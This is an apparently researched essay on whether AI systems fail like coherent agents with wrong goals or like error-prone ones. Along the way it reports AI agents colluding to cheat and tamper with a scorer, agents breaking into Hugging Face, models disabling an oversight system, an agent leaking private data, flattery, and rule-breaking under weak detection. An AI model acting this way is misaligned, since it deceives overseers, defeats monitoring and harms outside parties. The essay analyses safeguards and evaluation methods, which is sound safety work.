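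However, *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, shows that a program can sometimes learn more from irrational people than from rational ones if it models their irrationality correctly. For example, an ideal agent who prefers tea to coffee will choose tea every time, whether she likes it slightly more or much more. A person who follows the Boltzmann model will choose tea 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more to him than coffee and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more, so the frequency of his mistakes reveals how strong his preference is.

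But Chan and colleagues also found that using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person moving around a grid heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A program that assumes the Boltzmann model wrongly concludes that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more, when she never considered the distant one.

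### What language models expect of people

Language models pick up an implicit view of human behaviour from their training. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this view using 9,831 choices between gambles, each made by at least 15 people. A typical choice might be between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10. The study compared five language models' predictions of what people would choose with people's actual choices and with the gamble that had the higher expected value (average payout).

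The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| | With the higher expected value | With people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | n/a |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

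The stronger models predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payout, but people often don't. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions didn't closely match either rational choices or people's actual choices, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities entirely.

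"Rational" has a narrow meaning here. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, but she may still be maximising expected utility if she dislikes risk. The results therefore show that the models made poor predictions, but not that people were irrational whenever they chose the option with the lower average payoff.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models could infer preferences from choices. They took 47 choices between groups of sweets from an earlier experiment and asked the models to rank them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's own, and both were close to a rational model's. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation with people's ranking was 0.87. So people also expect others to be more rational than they are. This could explain why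 a language model's picture of people seems convincing even when it is wrong, and it means that people who rate a model's answers may fail to notice the problem.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may represent people differently. Most later research studies the models' own choices. Bini and Jin (2026) tested leading models with experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. On tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, while on tasks about beliefs they often gave the rational answer. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes that language models reproduce the textbook solution to a well-known game, whereas people depart from it because their reasoning is limited. Bini and Jin's results on preferences suggest that this is at best partly true.

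One of the games Teo discusses, the beauty contest, also depends on what a player expects of others. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average can't be above 100, so nobody should pick a number above 67. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick one above 44, and so on down to 0. But real people don't reason this far. If the others average 50, the best choice is about 33, and a player who picks 0 because he expects everyone to be ideal will probably lose. According to Teo, language models have chosen numbers closer to 0 than people did in the original experiments. They may have expected too much of the other players, or they may have known the textbook answer. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests models against records of real people's choices in this game.

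In the off-switch game, a robot that overestimated how rational people are would underestimate *e* and let people stop it more often than it otherwise would. But the same mistake would make it worse at learning what people want. It would mistake the lapses of the woman with the report for preferences, and might bring her more messages. If its designers corrected its view of people, it would serve her better but might have less reason to let her switch it off. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so they may not respond in this way. If a robot did maximise expected utility, designers who wanted it to serve people well and still accept shutdown would need to make that acceptance depend on something other than its opinion of human judgement.

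## Do AI systems fail like ideal agents with wrong goals?

Much of the theory about ideal agents describes a machine that reliably pursues the wrong goal, like the embezzler who plans his theft for years. A machine can also do harm without pursuing any goal steadily, for instance by deleting the wrong folder on one run in fifty. That machine is more like the bookkeeper who takes cash on an impulse. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out which kind of machine today's AI systems more closely resemble.

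### Ranking sixty entities

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, meaning that their behaviour is harder to explain by a single goal. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. Humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, but their behaviour is inconsistent and often self-defeating. Many fears about superintelligent AI rest on the opposite assumption, that a more intelligent machine will also be more coherent.

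To test it, he recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five scientists then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it.

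This is evidence about what a few scientists think, and they disagreed widely about coherence. Part of the problem was that the question asked both how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how much the entity undermined itself. A doctor who also raises children and plays the cello has no single goal, but she may not undermine herself at all. A single utility function explains a thermostat's behaviour better than hers only because the thermostat does so little. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because we understand fewer of their actions.

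He also points out that a less coherent agent can be more effective. Suppose one machine has 10 units of ability and applies 90% of it coherently, while another has 100 units and applies only half coherently. The second still has 50 units working towards its goals, compared with 9 for the first. So even if the theory is true, more intelligent machines will not necessarily be less dangerous.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

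Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with a measurement. (Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers.) They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other:

error = bias² + variance

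They call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is 0, and we measure error by squaring the distance from it. Four systems might then score as follows.

| Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 or −3 at random | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
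| 5 or 1 at random | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 or −0.1 at random | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The first two systems are equally inaccurate, but the first always errs in the same way, as an ideal agent with a wrong goal would, while the second errs in no consistent direction. The last system is nearly perfect and still has an error-incoherence of 1, because the measure depends on the makeup of the errors, regardless of their size.

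Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), tried to fix bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they felt about being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, and for the software tasks they recorded which automatic tests each fix passed. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared distance with a measure that compares probabilities, and two other measures gave similar results.

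### Longer reasoning and larger models

On all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the models wrote out longer reasoning before answering or took more actions. For open-ended safety questions, which had no right answer to measure bias against, the answers themselves varied more when the models reasoned longer. When asked about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

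Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could be the cause rather than length. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half, and did the same for the software repairs. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but more of their error came from variance.

Size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions of every difficulty. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed about the same or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models on the artificial task of imitating a procedure that moves step by step towards a function's lowest point. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they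 learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance. Averaging nine answers from the system that gives 3 or −3 at random cuts the variance from 9 to 1, but averaging doesn't change the error of the system that always gives 3. The researchers confirmed this pattern by combining up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. An agent that acts in the world can rarely do this, because it can't average actions such as sending an email.

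From these results, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. But they think a system may quite coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Their experiments could not measure this danger, because they saw no important difference between what training rewarded and what people wanted on the tasks they chose.

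### What the measure leaves out

Critics objected that error-incoherence is not what people normally mean by incoherence. A broken chatbot that answers "yes" to everything has an error-incoherence of 0, while a highly capable system can score 1 if its rare errors are all different. Varied behaviour can also serve a consistent goal. A good rock-paper-scissors player changes her moves unpredictably, and would look erratic to someone who compared them with a fixed list of correct moves.

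The researchers accepted that their original term, "incoherence", had caused confusion. They revised their account to say that they measure only the make-up of errors, not how often a model fails or how consistent it is when it succeeds. They still think the measure matters for safety, because a system whose errors vary from run to run is unlikely to be pursuing the same wrong goal each time. This seems reasonable as long as the runs are independent.

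Another objection is that longer attempts at a question might disagree more because of the question and not because of the model, since a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. One of the researchers' own results supports this objection. When they allowed models to do more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors inconsistent, error-incoherence should have risen. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign of trouble with a question rather than the cause of inconsistent errors.

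Critics also thought that the paper overstated its results on model size, since error-incoherence fell or stayed level in most comparisons between smaller and larger models. The researchers replied that it rose in two of three settings, but those two were Sohl-Dickstein's survey and the artificial task. The revised account describes the relationship as inconsistent, which is fairer. The models date from summer 2025, so newer ones may differ.

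A more basic difficulty is that bias need not come from a wrong goal. A pupil who has learned the wrong date for a battle will give it every time, although he is trying to answer correctly. Weakness of will can also cause bias. Suppose the woman with the unfinished report ought to work on it every morning, and we score her 1 when she does and 0 when she answers messages instead. If she answers messages on nine mornings out of ten, her average is 0.1, her squared bias is 0.81 and her variance is 0.09, so her error-incoherence is 0.1. We would get this figure whether she secretly preferred the messages or her self-control kept failing. So we can use the measure to learn whether an agent fails in the same way each time, but not whether the fault lies in its aim or in its agency.

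### Preferences that fit a utility function

Other experiments have found that larger models are more coherent, meaning that one utility function can account for more of their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which outcome they preferred by answering "A" or "B".

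Choosing between each pair of three outcomes takes a model three choices, which can turn out in eight ways. Two of the eight are cycles, like the traveller's preferences among three cities, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

The researchers then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Since a model may choose differently when someone asks it again, they gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and assumed that

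probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the average utility of the parrot is 1 higher than that of the alternative and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

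Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but an ideal expected utility maximiser would name that option every time.

These findings do not contradict those of Hägele and colleagues, because Mazeika and colleagues studied short answers about what is better, while Hägele and colleagues studied what happens when a model tries to get something right. In the same way, someone can rank 500 dinners consistently and still burn half the ones she cooks.

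Critics of *Utility Engineering* noticed that the order of the two options sometimes affected a model's answer more than the options themselves did. The researchers had asked each question in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent. The researchers argue that this is correct, because a person who does not care may also just say "A". Their reply is fair, but it suggests that many of the models' preferences are weak.

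Some of the preferences may also be snap judgements. In the most widely discussed result, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. One of the researchers later said that when models reasoned before answering, they traded lives at rates much closer to one for one. Critics added that a model might answer differently if it were given a different role or asked after a long conversation.

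Another limitation of the design is that a model that must say "A" or "B" cannot reveal a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues nonetheless treat decisive answers as a sign that the model's preferences are complete.

Preferences can also be coherent at any one time but conflict over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums delayed by up to five years, its choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, the bias that can make the woman with the report plan to write it and then answer messages instead when the day comes. Hyperbolic discounting fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, so by this measure the larger models were less like an ideal agent with one fixed scale of preferences.

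Most of this evidence concerns models' stated preferences. A better test would use their decisions, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues propose in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would do, and then work out how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for its decisions to be rational. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having a broken wrist and orders an X-ray. This is rational only if missing a fracture is at least four times as bad as taking a needless X-ray. If the model then decides against an X-ray for a similar patient whose chance it puts at 30%, no single weighting of the two mistakes can explain both decisions.

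### Stating the right choice and taking another

A model can also fail to do what its own reasoning recommends. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a game in which a player has 50 turns to earn as much as possible by pressing coloured buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own average. Pressing the best button found so far brings in money now, but trying a new one may reveal a better option.

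A well-known method for this game takes each button's average so far and adds a bonus, which is larger the less often the player has pressed it. The player then presses the button with the highest total. Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized language model from Google, to write out this method, do the calculations and act on them. Its calculations picked out the right button 87% of the time. But even then, it pressed that button on only 21% of turns. On 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for these greedy choices.)

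This looks like weakness of will, but it may not be. A diner who says she ought to try the new restaurant and then books a table at her usual one is weak-willed only if she meant what she said. The model wrote out the calculation because its instructions required it, and the calculation may have had little influence on which button it pressed.

The model's errors were not random, but tended towards buttons that had already given rewards. Such errors would count mostly as bias in Hägele and colleagues' terms, though there is no sign that the model had a wrong goal, since its greedy choices earned less reward. Other results suggest that it lacked a habit of exploring. With ten buttons to choose from, it tried only about 65% of them on average. When the researchers made it try every button first, it did nearly as well as the standard method. Training also helped smaller models, and a small extra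 reward for trying new buttons raised the share they explored from 50% to 70%.

The experiment shows that a model's correct statement of what to do is poor evidence that the model will do it. Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly, but they tested only small and medium-sized ones.

### Two agents with email accounts

Laboratory games leave out much of what can go wrong when people give AI systems real tools. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of AI agents fail. The agents were language models with their own email accounts, access to a chat server, long-term memory and control of a virtual computer. Each had an owner, but other people could contact it too.

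A researcher sent one of the agents, Ash, a made-up password. She was not Ash's owner. She asked Ash to keep the password secret, then told it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she pressed it, it offered to reset its whole email account as a "nuclear" option, and she approved this twice. Ash then wiped the email program on its own computer and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where Ash's owner could read it. Ash had lost access to its email, and its owner had to reinstall the program. The next day, Ash published a post about the incident that publicly revealed there had been a secret.

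If Ash had been an ideal agent with the wrong goal of hiding the password from its owner, it would have checked that the email was gone and kept quiet afterwards. It could also have suggested that the researcher change the password. Its failure is closer to that of Austin's general, who did not appreciate his situation. Ash used the right tool for removing a program but overlooked that the message was stored somewhere else.

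In another case, the researchers put emails containing invented personal details into the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. Someone other than its owner asked for the Social Security number in one of them, and Jarvis refused. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it unredacted, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical information.

No simple goal explains both replies. If Jarvis had aimed to protect its owner's privacy, it would have withheld the email, and if it had aimed to please whoever was asking, it would have given the number at once. But it may have consistently followed a crude rule, such as refusing requests that mention sensitive information. Repeating each request thirty times, as Hägele and colleagues did with their questions, could test this. If Jarvis always refused the first request and granted the second, its failure would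 be consistent but still wouldn't show that it had a wrong goal.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one case, and did not try to measure how often they do. The agents ran on early software with many faults, and the researchers were trying hard to make them fail. Most of the agents' actions began with a request from a person. The agents seldom used the tools that let them act on their own, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even after being told to work independently.

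### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger failure in July 2026 looked more like the coordinated pursuit of a wrong goal. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

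Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, published a summary under the same title. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working alone used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on their tasks. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of them joined. The motive they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive or tamper with it. They kept this up for days, divided the work and tried new approaches when old ones failed. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

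This is strong evidence that AI agents can pursue an unintended aim for a long time and despite obstacles. They had what Millgram calls determination, like the walker who goes round the children in the parking lot. Their aim of getting a good score was quite narrow and close to what a test requires, and the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Hägele and colleagues made an exception for this kind of failure, in which a system coherently pursues a badly specified target. However, the investigation did not establish how training had contributed.

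The agents were still far from ideal. They wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious, so they spent much of their effort getting round a check that did not exist. An ideal agent can have false beliefs, but one with so much time and help should have been able to correct this one. The agents also did not all behave alike. About 500 did not join the attack, and at least one declined because it judged another agent's actions to be malicious.

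The incident also shows a weakness in the argument that varied errors are less dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents, working alone, has a 1% chance of discovering a way to cheat. About 12 will find one, and anyone looking at the runs separately would see a rare, unpredictable failure. If those 12 can tell the others, all 1,200 can cheat. Something similar happened in July, when one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face and hundreds were using it within hours. Averaging many agents' answers cancels out their random errors, but if agents can copy each other, one agent's chance discovery can become a plan they all follow. Hägele and colleagues compared runs that could not communicate, so we cannot tell from their results how groups like this will behave.

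### Reading intentions into behaviour

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn researchers against taking for granted descriptions like "Ash wanted to protect a secret" or "the agents in July were plotting". They wrote a year before the incident, about claims that AI systems were scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that their developers did not intend.

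They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which people took to be a phrase she had invented. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded Nim's signing and analysed it statistically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, mostly repeated the signs for "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". He could have been making signs more or less at random until someone gave him what he wanted.

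Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in much of the research on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, a lack of comparison cases and no clear account of what would count as evidence. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled a system for overseeing them. This shows that they could do so, but it is weak evidence that they would without such an instruction.

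Researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it reached its answer. In one study, models often changed their answers after seeing a hint, but mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. The reasons the agents gave for attacking Hugging Face may therefore be incomplete. However, the case for a shared aim is also based on what the agents did over several days.

The warning applies equally to the language of defective agency. Saying that Gemma 2 knew what to do but lacked the will to do it describes a mind, as does saying that an AI got distracted by poetry. In both cases we should ask whether a more mundane explanation would account for the behaviour. But a mundane explanation is not always reassuring. Even if the agents in July were doing whatever had earned high scores in the past, much as Nim kept signing until he got his orange, they still broke into another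 company's systems.

To find out more, researchers need to vary the agents' circumstances. The agent that started the message board had decided that its task had no legitimate solution, so researchers could give some agents solvable tasks and others unsolvable ones, in a sealed system with nothing outside it to attack. If only the agents with unsolvable tasks cheated, this would suggest that agents cheat when honest work fails. If both groups cheated equally, researchers would have to look for the cause elsewhere, perhaps in the agents' training.

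## Is the ideal agent the worst case for safety?

Engineers have to choose safeguards for an AI system before they know how it will fail. Many AI safety researchers therefore prepare for a perfectly capable agent with bad aims. They reason that a safeguard that works against this agent will work against any weaker one. If they are right, the ideal agent is a good starting point for safety even if no real system resembles it.

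### The parallel with computer security

Cryptographers often reason like this. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on why researchers assume the worst, gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange private messages without first sharing a secret. Its inventors assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message. That is rarely true, but a method that defeats this eavesdropper also defeats one who reads every tenth message, while a method designed for the weaker eavesdropper might fail against the stronger one. If no method had worked, the cryptographers would have learned that people need a way to keep eavesdroppers off the line. A commenter on the essay adds that the worst case is also often easier to think about. A cryptographer who assumes that the eavesdropper reads everything doesn't have to estimate which messages she will miss.

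The comparison with AI is natural if the AI might look for a way past its safeguards. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares the designer of a very intelligent AI to a security engineer, whose opponents search creatively for any flaw. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano holds that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa. One of his reasons is that if an AI system could fail badly by itself, an attacker will probably cause that failure first.

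How much a flaw matters depends on whether anyone is searching for it. Suppose a house has 100 windows and the owner has left two unlocked. Someone who tries one window at random has a 2% chance of getting in, and if the owner locks one of the two, the chance falls to 1%. A burglar who tries every window will get in either way. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns researchers not to confuse these situations. A misaligned AI may search for flaws, but the training process that produces it does not. If half the models that training might produce were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one.

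The parallel also has a limit, which *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* discusses. A bank can't decide whether burglars exist, but developers have some influence over what their AI wants, so their first aim should be to avoid creating an adversary they would have to outwit.

### When mistakes help and when they hurt

Suppose a museum hires expert thieves to test its security. They will find out which paintings someone could steal, but not that a visitor who trips could put his elbow through a canvas, because a thief wants to sell the painting undamaged. The visitor, though less capable, can do damage that the thieves would take care to avoid.

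The worst-case argument works for safeguards that limit what any agent can do. A glass case strong enough to protect a painting from a thief also protects it from a clumsy visitor, since the thief could do anything to the case that the visitor could. The argument fails for safeguards that rely on what a capable agent would choose to do.

In some games, a capable opponent really is the worst case. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives an example from chess. One move is certain to win you a pawn. Another wins a rook after almost every reply, but one reply costs you your queen. If you plan for the worst, you take the pawn. You also take it if you expect an ideal opponent, because chess is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so she will find the reply that hurts you most. If she turns out to be a beginner, you have only been too careful. (With the usual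 values of 1 for a pawn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, you should try for the rook only if she has more than a 71% chance of missing that reply.)

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that a human's mistakes affect an AI differently when the two share a goal than when they compete. In their competitive example, the AI chooses a move that should earn it 3 against an ideal human, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the AI chooses a move that should earn them both 8 with an ideal human, but they get 1, the worst possible result, when the human makes a mistake.

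Carroll and colleagues then tested AI agents on a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make soup together. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with a program that imitated human play. Agents that had trained with a similar program did better with it. The pattern was the same, though weaker, when the agents played with real people.

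Developers and their AI systems are rarely in a zero-sum game. Even an embezzler doesn't want his firm to go bankrupt while he is still stealing from it. A badly motivated agent usually causes harm as a side effect of pursuing what it wants. Some harmful actions won't help it get what it wants, but a less capable agent may take them by mistake.

Game theory has a similar problem with groups. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes people bargaining round a table. If everyone stays, they each get 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and those who remain get 0. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, however many people there are. But suppose each person has a 1% chance of walking out for no good reason. With ten people at the table, staying is worth 2 × 0.99⁹ = 1.83 to each.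 With 70 people, it is worth slightly less than 1, so a rational person would do better to leave.

Halpern calls an arrangement immune to a given number of deviations if the people who keep to it lose nothing when that many others deviate. The bargainers' arrangement is not immune to even one deviation, but other arrangements can tolerate more. *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017) cites a proof that, in some games, honest players lose almost nothing as long as the number of faulty players stays below a threshold.

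Game theorists have also allowed for mistakes when defining the solution to a game. The economist Reinhard Selten required an equilibrium to hold even when there is a small chance that a player's hand "trembles" and she makes the wrong move, as Econlib explains. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) allows for larger failures by having each player prepare for opponents who, with some fixed probability, may do anything. In caution, this falls between assuming that opponents are always rational and assuming that they always do their worst.

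### A penalty that the agent ignores

Deterrence is a safeguard that relies on an agent's choices. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that he could stop your car by putting his own in its way, since you would then have to decide whether to crash. This works only if you are watching the road, because otherwise you would not know you had a decision to make.

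Suppose a forbidden action would gain an AI agent 5 but carry an even chance of a penalty of 20. The agent can expect

5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

so an ideal agent will leave the action alone, however bad its aims are and however many opportunities it gets. Now take an agent with the same aims that ignores the penalty one time in ten, rather as the bookkeeper takes cash on an impulse. On those occasions it considers only the gain of 5, and it acts. Over 50 independent opportunities, the chance that it never offends is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. It is therefore 99.5% certain to offend at least once, and on average it will do so five times.

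Doubling the penalty would lower the ideal agent's expected result from −5 to −15 but would not affect the other agent, which ignores penalties of any size. Giving that agent fewer opportunities would help more. With only five, the chance of an offence would fall to 41%.

These figures are illustrative and assume that lapses are independent. If instead one agent in ten always ignored the penalty and the rest never did, any given agent would have only a 10% chance of offending over the 50 opportunities. A few trials would also identify the agents that ignore the penalty. An agent that lapses at random is harder to identify, because it will pass a single trial nine times out of ten.

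### Errors that repeat

Someone who starts from defective agents will expect lapses, and an obvious remedy is to have the system do the same task several times. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions and gets 20% of them wrong at random. If we run it three times and take the majority answer, the result is wrong only when at least two runs are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

Repetition doesn't help if every run makes the same error, as it would if the system had a wrong aim. Real systems may make both repeated and random errors. The middle column of the table is for a system that gets the same 10% of questions wrong on every run and makes enough random errors on the others to bring its total error rate to 20%.

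| Runs | All errors random | Half random, half repeated | All errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |

This mixed system's error rate will not fall below 10%, however many times we run it. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined a model's answers.

A majority vote can even make things worse. The woman with the unfinished report answers messages on nine mornings out of ten. If we took three of her mornings and went by what she did on most of them, the result would be answering messages 97% of the time. So if her self-control is at fault, a majority vote over repeated mornings won't correct that either.

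Each starting point therefore suggests a safeguard that fails against the other kind of agent. Penalties can deter an ideal agent with bad aims, but not an agent that ignores them. Repeating a task helps when an agent makes random errors, but it does not correct a wrong aim. Using both safeguards may still not be enough for an agent that reasons well from false beliefs.

### Sound reasoning from a false picture

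*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that make the best choice given their beliefs, but whose assumptions prevent them from learning the truth. One example is a chatbot that can either flatter a user or correct him. It assumes that the chances of approval for flattery and for correction add up to 100%, so a higher chance for one must mean a lower chance for the other.

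Suppose users actually approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of flattering answers. The chatbot would do better to correct people. But if it starts by flattering them, it sees 60% approval, infers that corrections would get only 40%, and goes on flattering. If it starts by correcting people, it sees 80% approval, infers that flattery would get 20%, and goes on correcting them. It doesn't discover in either case that its assumption is false.

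If users approve of only 40% of corrections and 30% of flattering answers, the chatbot never settles on either. While it flatters people, it infers that corrections would get 70% approval, so it switches. While it corrects them, it infers that flattery would get 60%, so it switches back. An observer might think it had no stable aim, although it wants approval throughout and chooses rationally each time.

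Xu and colleagues looked for these patterns in language models from six families. The models made 50 choices in a row and could see the results of the last ten. They were reliably honest only when honesty usually earned approval and flattery usually didn't, and they switched between the two most often when neither usually earned approval. These results fit the theory, but they also fit a much simpler rule of repeating whatever has just earned approval and otherwise switching. They are therefore weak evidence that the models held the false assumption.

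Another of their experiments is directly relevant to deterrence. On each turn, a model could take a guaranteed 10 or break a rule, which gained it 100 if undetected and lost it 100 if detected. Breaking the rule yields more on average only if the chance of detection is below 45%. The researchers used instructions to give the models different beliefs about that chance.

| What the model believed about detection | How often it broke the rule |
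|---|---|
| At most 10% likely | Nearly always, even when detection was almost certain |
| Between 10% and 60% likely | Less often as the real chance rose, but often still sometimes above 45% |
| At least 90% likely | Almost never, even when there was no chance of detection |

The overconfident models behaved similarly in all six families and in repeated runs, so a majority vote among them would not have helped. They were wrong about the risk, not about what to aim for. However, the researchers supplied the beliefs, so the models may just have been following instructions. The experiment illustrates how a real risk can fail to deter a system that doesn't believe in it, but it doesn't show that AI systems form such beliefs on their own.

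Xu and colleagues conclude that deception depends on what a system can believe, not on the size of the penalty. But by their own formula, a penalty above 800 would deter a system that put the chance of detection at 10%. No penalty would deter the agent that sometimes ignores penalties altogether. Both agents break the rule, and an engineer would have to know why before deciding whether a larger penalty was worth trying.

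### Aims that change

An agent may also keep learning after deployment. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) describes a robot attendant in a nursing home. To be useful, the robot has to act without constant instructions, find its own ways of solving problems and learn from experience. Minai argues that the same abilities would let it disobey or deceive people, and that its values could change as it learned.

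The attendant could do well in every test, work competently all year and end up wanting something different. Neither an ideal agent with bad aims nor an agent that lapses is a good model of this, because Omohundro's ideal agent protects its goals from change, and the bookkeeper keeps her decent aim even when she fails to act on it.

Minai thinks developers should settle for bounded alignment instead of perfect alignment. An agent with bounded alignment behaves in ways that are almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He models the idea on bounded rationality, and expects no more of an AI agent than of a well-behaved person or a trained animal. He recommends teaching agents values in stages as their abilities grow, as people do with children, instead of building a capable system first and correcting it afterwards. Even then, he expects that an agent's values may fail under stress.

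This is a position paper without experiments, and its main analogy is shaky because Minai also argues that future AI agents will be very unlike animals, which makes it hard to infer their limits from those of animals and people. "Almost always" may also be good enough for one job and not for another. If 99.9% of a robot's actions are acceptable, about one in every 1,000 will not be. A restaurant could tolerate a robot waiter that spilled soup that often, but a nursing home could not accept serious medication errors at the same rate.

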